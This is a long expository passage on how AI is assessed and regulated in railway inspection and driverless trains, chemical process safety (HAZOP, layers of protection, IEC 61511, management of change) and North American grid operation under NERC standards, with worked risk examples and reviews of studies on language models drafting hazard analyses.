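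The team then looked for a similar system already in use. A scanner from the Finnish company VR FleetCare checks for loose bolts and broken springs, and a Swiss train uses AI to find defects in rails. Both assist human inspectors, and Walter and Hegemann knew of no system that had replaced them.

That left explicit risk estimation. Experts from inside and outside the industry identified hazards and rated them using the risk categories in EN 50126. Where AI contributed to an unacceptable risk, the team assigned the hazard to one or more of 12 topics, such as image quality, labelling and monitoring. For each topic it drew a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming a safety case. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims are below it, and the measures that the supplier must show it has carried out are at the bottom.

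DB has not published the full trees. The table shows what an argument about a torn cable might look like, using five of the project's topics and invented details.

| Claim | What could make it false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras see every part that staff now inspect | A pipe hides the cable from the robot | A part-by-part comparison with the inspection plan |
| The pictures are clear enough | Snow or oil covers the tear | Trials on wet and dirty trains, with automatic rejection of poor pictures |
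| The "normal" training pictures show sound cables | Someone labelled a torn cable as normal | A second inspector's check of the labels |
| Staff act on the warnings | False alarms are so common that staff ignore them | A limit on false alarms per train, measured in the workshop |
| The system keeps working | A refit changes the colour of the cables | Monitoring of the scores and new tests after each refit |

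Like the medical device regulators, Walter and Hegemann warn against letting test data leak into the training set, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If pictures of the same train appear in both sets, the model may do well because it recognises that train's scratches and stains.

The argument also includes a shadow experiment, in which the AI inspects trains alongside the staff, who still decide what gets repaired. It draws on a principle in EN 50126 that a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Suppose staff miss one torn cable in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the AI misses fewer, it would have to find 59 torn cables without missing any. If the workshops see ten a year, that would take about six years. The comparison would also leave out any tear that both the staff and the AI miss.

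The team used the AI Act even though it had not settled whether ARGO was a high-risk system. It added the Act's requirements for data governance, documentation, record-keeping and instructions to the safety requirements in its hazard log. Walter and Hegemann found that the Act lacked the technical detail they needed. It served as a checklist of topics, and the engineers had to decide how each topic applied to a camera under a train.

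### Certifying a train without a driver

Driverless metros have run for years, mostly on lines that people and cars cannot easily enter. A regional train on open track may meet a fallen tree, a car or a child, and today the driver watches for them. The German research project safe.trAIn investigated how to certify AI to take over this task. In *safe.trAIn*, a keynote about the project, Zeller (2025) of the train maker Siemens said that with current technology only machine learning could do the task, and that no standard contained a generally accepted method for showing that AI meets a safety integrity level (SIL).

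The project used the driver as its reference system under the Common Safety Method. The AI had to be "overall as good as driver", which the researchers translated into a probability of failure on demand of about 1%, or one missed obstacle in 100. That rate is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the target is far less demanding than those for signals.

About 300 encounters without a miss would be enough to test it. Pictures from the same encounter can't be counted as separate encounters, because a train approaching a person may take hundreds of them, and if a grey coat blends into the stones in one, it will probably do so in the rest. Zeller rightly proposes measuring the rate over a set of scenarios, but somebody still has to choose scenarios that represent what trains will meet. Real obstacles are rare, so the project combined real data with simulation.

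The measure has other limits. It counts only missed obstacles, so a train that braked hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags could score perfectly even if the braking made standing passengers fall. The word "overall" also allows the AI to be worse than a driver in some situations if it is better in others. For example, it might see further at night but miss a crouching track worker whom a driver would notice.

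To reach 1%, the researchers combined cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They also combined AI detectors with conventional ones. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in ten would together miss one in 100, but only if their misses were unrelated. Heavy fog could blind both at once, so the safety case needs evidence about how often they fail together.

In one test of whether the model recognised obstacles for the right reasons, the researchers measured how strongly it relied on the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". Both concepts received identical scores in one part of the network, and the researchers concluded that the model was responding to something the pictures had in common, perhaps the track around the object. A count of correct answers could easily have missed this. The method has no agreed threshold for a good score, so it is better at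 finding problems than at proving that none exist.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues describe a method they developed for the safety case. They start from a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as wrong labels or unreliability in rare situations. For each weakness, they work out what it would mean for the train, set requirements that they can check, and gather evidence that the weakness is absent or under control. This gives an assessor something definite to examine, which EN 50716 does not, but it cannot rule out weaknesses that are not yet known.

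Zeller reported a target and a method but no measured failure rate for the complete system, so the project has yet to show that AI can match a driver. It has shown what a supplier would need to prove, and its researchers took their findings to standards committees. One published result, listed in DIN's *safe.trAIn*, is a specification of terminology for AI in railways, which is useful but far short of an acceptance test.

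### Overlapping laws and long contracts

Train manufacturers face other EU digital laws besides the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and the Data Act gives customers rights to the data that products generate. UNIFE (2025), the European association of rail suppliers, argued that such laws suit consumer goods better than trains. A new type of train can take seven years from contract to authorisation, followed by seven to ten years of deliveries. A law that takes effect during that time can change the requirements for trains already ordered and leave one fleet under several sets of rules.

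UNIFE asked for a 24-month pause in the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus later delayed the requirements for AI in products by 12 months. UNIFE also wants metros and trams to be treated like main line trains, to which the Act applies only through rail law. The EU's technical rules for rail interoperability do not cover urban rail, so the same obstacle detector could be subject to different rules on a tram and on a regional train.

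The rules do conflict, although UNIFE's members would also save money if lawmakers granted these requests. CENELEC acknowledges in EN 50716 that security threats call for fast software updates, while safety-related software needs thorough testing and approval before any update. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. UNIFE wants manufacturers in sectors such as critical infrastructure to be allowed to inform only the customer, because publishing the details carries high risks for railways. Attackers could use the details against any train still waiting for an approved update.

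UNIFE also asks the Commission to request harmonised standards for AI in rail, so that suppliers can follow one set of rules that fits their existing safety assessments. CENELEC's railway committee would be the obvious body to write them, but in prA1 it has just declined to set any requirements for AI because it considers the field too immature.

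## Process safety

Process safety is the engineering work of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites such as chemical plants. A railway can demand a safety case for a signal from its manufacturer, but a chemical plant has no single manufacturer. Its dangers depend on how the chemicals, vessels, pipes, control software and operators affect one another, so the company that runs the site has to analyse them together.

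The industry's worst accident was at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and the escaping gas killed more than 3,000 people. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) the following March (CCPS, 2026), and legislators tightened the rules for hazardous sites. The EU's AI Act leaves out the law on major-accident sites, so an AI model that a plant builds for its own reactors falls mostly under these older rules.

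### How a HAZOP finds hazards

The usual way to look for hazards in a plant is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). About six people, including someone who knows how the plant runs, review the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, valves and sensors. The chair divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, temperature and pressure in each one. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation from the design. The team records its possible causes and consequences, the existing safeguards and the action needed.

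These entries are for an invented reactor in which two chemicals react and give off heat.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow of cooling water | The pump stops | The reaction runs away and bursts the reactor | Alarm and operator, automatic trip, relief valve | Check that the relief valve is large enough for a runaway |
| More flow of the second chemical | The controller opens the feed valve too far | The same | The same | Find out whether the alarm and the controller share a sensor |
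| Reverse flow in the feed pipe | Pressure in the reactor exceeds pressure in the pipe | The chemicals react in the storage tank | Non-return valve | Consider a second valve of another type |

HAZOP works fairly well for AI in one respect, because the team only needs to know that a controller could open a valve too far, not why it would. However, teams normally consider one failure at a time, which is reasonable when separate controllers handle the feed, the cooling and the pressure. An AI that sets all three could get them all wrong at once. *Is AI a 'Ghost in the Machine'?*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, the magazine of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), suggests that engineers may need to re-evaluate HAZOP before they apply it to AI systems.

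### Layers of protection, with and without AI

A HAZOP lists the safeguards but doesn't show whether they are good enough. Engineers check this for the more serious scenarios with layers of protection analysis. As with the pressure vessel's shutdown, they multiply how often the trouble starts by each layer's chance of failure, then compare the result with a target. The figures below are illustrative, and the target is one burst reactor in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year.

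| | Conventional controller | AI controller that also supplies the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway starts | 0.1 times a year | Once a year |
| The relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The operator fails to respond to the alarm | 1 in 10 | No credit |
| The automatic trip fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The reactor bursts | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻³ a year |

In the right-hand column, the company has installed an AI controller that gets more product out of the reactor by running it hotter, so runaways start ten times as often. The AI also monitors the temperature and raises the alarm. If it misreads the temperature, it can start a runaway without sounding the alarm that the operator relies on. The multiplication is only valid for layers that fail independently of the original fault and of each other, so the engineer has to remove the operator's layer from the calculation. The result is a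 hundred times the target, although the relief valve and the trip are as good as before.

Giving the alarm its own sensor and wiring, outside the AI, would reduce the frequency to 10⁻⁴ bursts per year. To reach the target, the company would also have to make the trip ten times more reliable, or run the reactor cooler and give up some of the extra product. If the trip used the same temperature sensor as the AI, a fault in that sensor could disable both. Only the relief valve would then count as protection, and the frequency would be one burst in 100 years.

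AI agents can apply the independence rule, at least in a draft design. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the design of an ammonia plant, including its HAZOP. In one scenario, a faulty temperature controller overheats a furnace. The agents listed that controller's high-temperature alarm among the safeguards but marked it "not credited", because it belonged to the loop that had failed.

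### IEC 61511 and the limits on credit

The automatic trip is a safety instrumented system made up of a sensor, a programmed unit that determines when to act, and a valve or switch that stops the process. IEC 61511 adapts the lifecycle and safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 to such systems in process plants. Companies must keep the trip separate enough from the ordinary control system.

Two rules in IEC 61511 limit how much a better controller can improve the calculated risk. A company may not assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), unless the system was developed to the standard. It may also count an alarm or other safeguard inside that system as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The conventional controller in the example is roughly at both limits.

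The limits would normally apply to an AI controller as well. Even if it were excellent and runaways became extremely rare, the company would still have to assume about 0.1 control failures a year. With the alarm inside the AI, the calculated frequency of a burst would be 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the target. The company would struggle to justify a lower failure rate, even for a good controller, because showing with 95% confidence that runaways start less than once in 100 years would take 300 reactor-years without one.

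Putting a neural network inside the trip itself would be even harder. IEC 61511 refers developers of safety software written in general-purpose programming languages to IEC 61508, which advises against AI at SIL 2 and above.

### What the law requires when a plant adds AI

In 1974, workers at a plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. No suitably qualified engineer checked the design. The pipe failed, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people. Safety engineers now insist on management of change, a procedure for reviewing and approving a modification before anyone makes it, and the law requires it at many hazardous sites.

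In the United States, the requirement is part of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which covers sites with dangerous chemicals above set quantities. The rule predates modern AI, but it applies to changes in technology, equipment and procedures as well as chemicals. Before a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up and update the plant's safety information.

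An engineer would therefore have to explain why the company wants the AI controller and what evidence supports it. The assessment of its effect on safety should include the starting frequency and the lost alarm, though OSHA doesn't require a layers-of-protection calculation. Operators would need instructions for what to do when the AI behaves oddly and how to run the reactor after switching the AI off. If they have relied on the AI for a year, they may also need practice running the reactor without it.

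The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump of the same type qualifies, but a retrained model probably doesn't, because nobody has a complete specification of the old model's behaviour to compare it with. On this reading, the company has to review every retraining, and a model that keeps learning in service would change constantly without anyone authorising it. The company also has to review updates that a vendor makes over the internet, so it needs a contract that prevents unannounced ones.

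A company could also miss a change that stays within its existing limits. If the approved temperature range is 150 to 180°C and operators have always stayed near 160°C, an AI could raise the reactor to 178°C without breaking a limit. But a runaway would then be more likely, and the original calculation would no longer describe the plant. Reviewers should check both how the AI will use the permitted range and whether it can leave it.

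The EU's Seveso III Directive, 2012/18/EU, applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set thresholds. Operators of the larger sites must have a safety management system that includes procedures for planning modifications, and smaller sites need comparable arrangements. Before making a change that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must also review its safety documents, update them where necessary and inform the authority of the updates. The operator is the first to judge whether a change is significant, and could easily treat an AI optimiser as minor because it doesn't alter the pipework, even if it raises the accident frequency a hundredfold.

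Authorities can penalise a company that ignores either law. Both laws depend on somebody tracing everything that a change affects, which AI can only partly do. Schweidtmann asked an AI agent to raise the ammonia plant's capacity by 20%. The agent took 49 minutes, cost $8.55 and changed 128 of the 161 files that another agent had expected the increase to affect. The automated checks then reported no errors, but the agent had not enlarged any pipes, and it estimated that the flow in 36 of them exceeded the design velocity. It disclosed this in its report, but a manager who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

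### What the sector's bodies have written

The law requires plant operators to assess AI controllers, but engineers also need to know what makes an assessment good. The process industry's own bodies have written surprisingly little about this.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at chemical sites and most other workplaces. Its policy is that existing law covers AI because the law sets objectives without prescribing methods. Employers must assess uses of AI that affect health and safety, and reduce the risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The policy describes how HSE applies this legal duty and is not itself a rule. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates the policy to January 2026. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27, which puts it in much the same position as Britain's rail regulator.

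*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes research by HSE scientists into how companies actually use AI. According to HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (2025), an HSE report draws on about 250 case studies, and the control of equipment and process plant is one of the four main uses. This work gives regulators examples to build guidance on.

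The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the American edition of IEC 61511. Its November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, describes AI as immature, "with no well-established assurance regime", and calls for comprehensive standards, but contains no requirements. ISA (2025) also forbids customers to enter its standards into AI tools, so an engineer may not ask a language model to check a trip against ISA's edition.

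The IEC team that maintains IEC 61511 has 94 members. The secretary of its parent committee, Belliardi (2026), told an American workshop in May that, in his own opinion, AI in manufacturing "still needs to fulfill the current standards" (*IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*). The projects he presented included a third edition of IEC 61508, the general specification TS 22440 and a new series on industrial AI agents, but none was specifically about AI under IEC 61511. He considers cyber security standards for AI-heavy plants more urgent than functional safety standards, partly because an attacker could disable the safety functions.

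NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a voluntary recommendation, NE 194, that specifies an interface between a plant's control system and external optimisation software. It covers switching the software on and off and checking both incoming data and the values the software sends back, with limits the plant can set. NAMUR wrote it for advanced process control in general, but an AI optimiser could use the same interface. The interface would limit what a faulty AI could do to the plant, but the checks would probably sit in the ordinary control system and so could receive little risk-reduction credit under IEC 61511.

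CCPS and IChemE's work on AI has so far consisted mostly of events. CCPS ran a conference on process safety and big data in 2025 and now counts software and AI among the industries it serves. In the annual report, its director highlights 2025 titles on subjects such as ammonia, phosgene and batteries, but none on AI. IChemE (2025) reported that its Safety Centre would publish guidelines on management of change that December. It listed no AI guideline but mentioned a lecture called "Artificial Intelligence – a solution in search of a problem". In January 2026 IChemE held a webinar, *Merging Human Expertise with AI for Better Safety Management* (2026), on using language models in hazard analysis and safety arguments.

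The sector can partly justify this restraint, because HAZOP and layers of protection analysis work for any technology. But layers of protection analysis starts from how often an initiating failure occurs, and nobody has published an accepted figure for an AI controller. CCPS publishes a book of such figures for conventional equipment. Adding an entry for AI would help plants more than another position paper, but member companies would first have to share their records of AI failures with CCPS.

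### Language models as hazard analysts

HAZOPs take a team days or weeks, so companies would like AI to do some of the work. AI is already fast enough. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report producing about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. The HAZOP for Schweidtmann's ammonia plant cost about $12 in model fees, including review by other agents. Establishing whether the rows are right is much harder than producing them.

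Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram and prompt, and compared the results with a worksheet that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can look much like an expert's even when most of its scenarios are wrong. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which only about 13 would be valid even at the highest of those rates. The models also favoured procedural safeguards, such as instructions to staff, over engineered ones, which tend to be more reliable.

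These percentages are out of date as a measure of AI, since the models tested included GPT-4o and others of its generation. Newer models would not fix the problem with the comparison, which is that a worksheet records what one group of experts thought of, and a model that matches it may share their omissions. No published trial seems to have had a current model and a live HAZOP team study the same plant while independent engineers counted the hazards that each found, missed and invented. Liang and Sin relied on experts' qualitative judgements because few industrial HAZOPs are available for testing.

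Schweidtmann's experiment provides some evidence about missed hazards. A separate agent planted 12 faults in the ammonia design without seeing the rules that the automated checks use. The checks identified four, including a trip that shared its sensor with the control loop it was supposed to guard against. For five others, they reported only that something had changed. One of these was a relief valve set to open above the design pressure of its vessel. The other three faults raised no warning. They included a pressure-reducing valve altered to fail open, the kind of hazard a HAZOP team looks for. The checks were fixed rules, so these results don't measure what the language model would have noticed. Agents reviewing the design found some real defects, such as heat exchangers for which nobody had considered a burst tube. No independent engineer has reviewed the plant, so how many hazards the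 agents missed is unknown.

AI models also invent failures and safeguards. In *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, Jamieson describes an early HAZOP tool his company built. No matter how carefully the developers refined the prompts, it sometimes produced failures that were not credible or drew conclusions that its information could not support. An invented safeguard is more dangerous than an invented hazard, which wastes the team's time. In a laboratory safety test in *PolyReal* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model described a relief valve that was not in the photograph. If a HAZOP team accepted such a valve and gave it the usual credit, the calculated accident frequency would be a hundred times too low. Somebody should therefore check every safeguard in an AI draft against the diagram, and preferably against the plant.

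Human teams are not a perfect standard either. *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models* (Taylor, 2025) follows up risk analyses of 105 process plants, which were made over 36 years using HAZOP and other methods. The plants had 82 major accidents that killed 168 people. An analysis can foresee an accident without preventing it, so these figures do not show how many hazards the analysts missed. But comparing analyses with later accidents is a better test than comparing one worksheet with another.

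A quicker version of that test uses accident reports. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives models the facts from official investigations, without the causes or conclusions, asks for a hypothesis, and checks it against the investigators' findings. This tests incident analysis more than HAZOP, because the model is told that something went wrong and its training data may include accounts of famous accidents.

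A company in the United States could not replace its HAZOP team with a model, because OSHA requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including an employee with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the method. The Norwegian energy company Equinor has a tool that simulates equipment failures and drafts a worksheet. Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* likewise presents the draft as preparation for a chaired team, "not an automatic approval mechanism".

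A draft can still weaken the team's work. People who receive 200 completed rows may spend the meeting correcting them and never consider a deviation that the model left out. HSE is funding or supporting research into how relying on AI affects people's judgement in major-hazard industries. In the meantime, a team could work through each section of the plant before opening the model's draft, then check the draft for anything the team had missed. This would lose much of the time saved, but the team would still do its own analysis.

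## Electric power

Engineers from North America's electricity companies draft rules for their industry. Unlike CCPS's guidelines for chemical companies, these rules are legally binding and carry fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. None of the rules now in force deals with AI as a tool for running the grid, but several already restrict how an operator can use it.

### The 2003 blackout

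On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back, and shut off automatically. Their load moved to other lines, which then overloaded. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working earlier that afternoon without alerting anyone, so the operators did not realise how serious the problem was. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

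NERC, which the industry had founded after a blackout in 1965, already had rules for running the grid. A US-Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of them, but the rules were voluntary, so nobody could fine the companies. The task force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act (NERC, 2023). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then certified NERC to write and enforce the standards, and the first of them became binding in June 2007.

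The fines can be large. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a blackout that began when an engineer disabled protection equipment while working on a faulty switch.

### How a draft becomes a binding rule

A team of engineers, mostly from the companies that will have to comply, drafts each standard and publishes it for comment. The draft then goes to a ballot of voters from ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. A later edition of NERC's manual (2023) gives each segment equal weight so that no one or two interests can dominate, but a segment with fewer than ten voters gets only a tenth of the full weight for each voter. The draft passes with two thirds of the weighted vote (FERC, 2020).

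In this invented ballot, only three segments vote.

| Segment | For | Against | Segment's weight | Weighted votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Generators | 60 | 20 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Small electricity users | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 114 | 70 | 2.4 | 1.65 |

The draft gets 1.65 out of 2.4, or 69%, and passes. Without the four small users, it would have got 62.5% and failed. Real ballots can be as close. According to Texas RE, which oversees reliability in Texas, a definition covering equipment such as solar farms and batteries failed with 44% in one ballot and passed with 67.55% in the next, in April 2024.

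NERC's board then has to adopt the standard and send it to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem by a set date. Once FERC has approved a standard, either NERC or FERC can enforce it.

The companies therefore have great influence over the rules that bind them, and few customers take part to balance it. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper from a task force on reforming the process, reports that membership of the ballot body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short of members. In 2024 the industry failed to agree on two standards that FERC had ordered, one of them on keeping generators running in cold weather. NERC's board completed both under a special power that it had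 held for more than a decade but never used. In February 2026 the board accepted proposals for a faster process, according to MRO's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*. The proposals include simpler ballots and an expedited route for urgent standards.

### Surviving the loss of any one element

The most important rule in running a power grid is that the grid must survive the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of elements in service.

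Suppose three identical lines carry power into a city, and each can carry 500 MW. Together they could carry 1,500 MW, but if one failed at that load, the other two would have to carry 750 MW each and would soon fail as well. The operator therefore limits the total to 1,000 MW. If a line fails, the remaining two are at their limit and the grid may not withstand another failure, so the operator has to reduce the flow or bring in power from elsewhere. NERC's standards require operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, because its ability to withstand another failure changes with demand, the weather and each line lost.

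Computers do this by simulating the loss of each element in turn. A grid with 5,000 elements needs 5,000 simulations, which is manageable, but it has about 12.5 million possible pairs of losses, and simulating them all in half an hour is much harder. A machine learning model can pick out the pairs most likely to cause trouble, which are then simulated in full. This is a good use of AI because the conventional program still checks the loss of each individual element, and a pair that the model overlooks would probably have gone unchecked anyway. Using the model to skip some of the single-element simulations would save little time and could put the operator in breach of the rule.

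AI can also produce a failure that the single-loss rule does not cover. An operator might keep enough reserve to replace its largest generator, of 1,000 MW, and use one model to forecast the output of ten wind farms of 300 MW each. If the model does not account for ice on the blades and overestimates each farm's output by 180 MW, the grid is 1,800 MW short although no element has failed.

### A forecast that is good on average

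Forecasting is the most established use of AI on the grid. Operators predict demand, wind and sunshine for the coming hours and days, then decide which power stations should be ready to run. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes both forecasting and decision support, in which a model gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. In switching advice, for example, the model suggests which lines to open or close to relieve an overload. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more cautious about the trials at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. It concludes that AI has enormous potential but that the company won't realise it overnight.

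Vendors usually quote a forecast model's average error, which can hide the errors that matter most. An operator comparing its old demand model with a new one over the 8,760 hours of a year could miss those errors if it looked only at the average.

| | Old model | New AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 8,750 ordinary hours | 2% | 1% |
| Error in the 10 hours of a severe cold spell | 2% | 12% too low |
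| Average error over the year | 2% | 1.01% |
| Shortfall in the cold spell, with demand at 50,000 MW | 1,000 MW at most | 6,000 MW |

The new model's average error is half the old model's. But if the operator holds 3,000 MW of reserve, it can easily cover the old model's worst error, while the new model's worst error leaves the grid 3,000 MW short at the coldest time of the year. Unless neighbouring grids can help, the operator has to cut customers off.

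Testing the model only on extreme weather may not reveal the problem. Averaged over the 88 most extreme hours of the year, the new model's error is only 2.25%, barely worse than the old model's. The operator needs to compare the largest individual errors, in megawatts, with its reserve. Even then, it may have little evidence. Ten years of records contain 87,600 hours, but the severe cold may come from three or four storms, and the hours within one storm are too alike to count as separate tests.

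NERC regulates the results that grid operators achieve, not the forecasts they use. For instance, an operator that loses a large generator must restore the balance between supply and demand within 15 minutes, whatever software it used to plan the day. This gives operators a strong incentive to test their models properly, but the incentive is weaker for events so rare that the manager who buys the model may never see one.

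### What the industry has written about AI

NERC has discussed AI several times without regulating it. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, its response to the US Department of Energy, concentrated on how AI could support reliability. According to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC also committed to monitoring the risks, including AI's demand for electricity and the possible need for stronger cyber security. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is also advisory.

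The technical societies have described what AI can do. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on AI in network operation. Its report, finished in mid-2024, covers uses such as reducing data overload for operators, and is meant to inform control-room professionals about how mature the methods are. PSRC, a committee of the electrical engineers' professional body IEEE, studied the relays that disconnect faulty equipment. Its *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults occur when, for example, a live wire falls on dry ground and draws too little current to trip an ordinary relay. AI is attractive here because the conventional method often fails, and a wire that stays live can start a fire or kill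 somebody.

EPRI, a utility-funded research institute, launched a consortium with technology companies in 2025 to develop AI for the power industry. Its AI director told Utility Dive that executives who had been sceptical five years earlier were now using AI in projects. Practical help with decisions about AI is scarcer. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory and a consultancy produced a workbook for grid operators, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). It warns that 95% of organisations across industries report little or no measurable return on their AI investments.

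None of these documents is binding, and no mandatory standard for AI as an operating tool appears to be in preparation. The AI rules that NERC is writing concern data centres as electricity customers. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line caused about 1,500 MW of data centre load to disconnect itself almost at once, leaving the grid with too much power. After this and similar events, FERC ordered NERC on 16 July 2026 to submit standards for such loads by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC's proposed definition of these sites, quoted by PJM (2026), expressly includes those used to train and run AI. The standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer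 to adoption*. NERC submitted them to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

The project took about eight months from its authorisation in March, whereas a European standard takes six years on average. It built on a non-binding guideline and an alert listing essential actions, both of which NERC had already published. The industry could therefore write a standard on AI in control rooms quickly if it wanted one. But FERC acted on data centres because NERC had documented disturbances that they caused. There is no comparable public record of AI advice going wrong, so a rule for control rooms may come only after an incident.

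### Existing rules that restrict AI

The rules on staff are probably the strongest limit on autonomous AI. NERC requires companies to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by examination, so an AI system can advise these operators but not replace them. Companies must also list the tasks on which reliability depends, train operators to do them and check that they can. If switching advice from an AI changes one of those tasks, the company has six months to check its operators again. The company would do well to include running the grid without the AI in that check, since people lose skills they don't use. A state audit in New York also cited a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

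Some equipment, such as a remedial action scheme, acts without waiting for an operator. It might disconnect a generator when a particular line fails, to stop the remaining lines from overloading. NERC's standards require an outside review before a company puts such a scheme into service or changes how it functions. An AI that opened circuit breakers by itself would probably need this review too, and each retraining might require another. Reviewing the AI would be much harder than reviewing a scheme with one trigger and one action, because a trained model has no complete specification.

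The CIP cyber security standards apply most fully to equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that advises control room operators on switching could meet this test. A cloud-hosted model that forecasts the next day's demand probably wouldn't, even though a bad forecast could leave the grid short of power that day. The test makes sense for sabotage, which it was written to address, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong AI output can do.

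For the equipment they cover, the CIP standards restrict remote access, protect sensitive information such as network diagrams, and require companies to manage risks from suppliers. An engineer therefore can't simply paste a substation diagram into a public chatbot. One standard, CIP-010, requires a company to keep track of the software on its systems and authorise changes. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells compliance services, points out that if a vendor updates the model behind an AI tool, the tool's behaviour may change while the recorded configuration stays the same, so the company's change process may miss the update. The OSHA rule for chemical plants would probably apply to such an update. NERC could close this gap by requiring companies to record the model version and vendors to announce updates.

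NERC and FERC revise these standards as technology changes. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 updated CIP standards that let companies use virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several separate systems. FERC said the change would let companies use more efficient tools and strengthen their cyber defences. By then, most other industries had relied on virtualisation for well over a decade.

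### Nine security agencies on AI in control systems

The most detailed official advice for grid operators comes from outside the industry. In December 2025 nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It applies equally to water works and factories. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here for the American agency that led the work, is voluntary and has four principles:

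- Understand AI, including how it can fail, and train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor.
- Use AI only where it suits the task better than established technology, and control what data the vendor receives.
- Assign responsibility for the AI, and test it away from live equipment first.
- Keep people in charge, monitor the AI and make sure that the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control.

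The agencies' most concrete advice is on network design. The control system should send data out to the AI, which should have no permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over a maintenance model on the office network can't use it to reach the circuit breakers. This design works for forecasts and maintenance advice, but an AI that controls equipment directly needs some way to send commands. The agencies advise limiting such control unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems may escalate before operators notice. A protection relay has to act within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision. For relays, the advice therefore amounts to keeping AI out or limiting it by conventional means.

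The agencies are blunter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. They see a place for these models mainly on business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the control system. Language models have improved considerably in the year since, but better accuracy doesn't resolve the agencies' other objection, that the models' reasoning is hard to audit. A model that only summarises alarms is a harder case. The operator still makes the decision, but with 200 alarms on the screen and two minutes to act, may have to rely on the summary alone.

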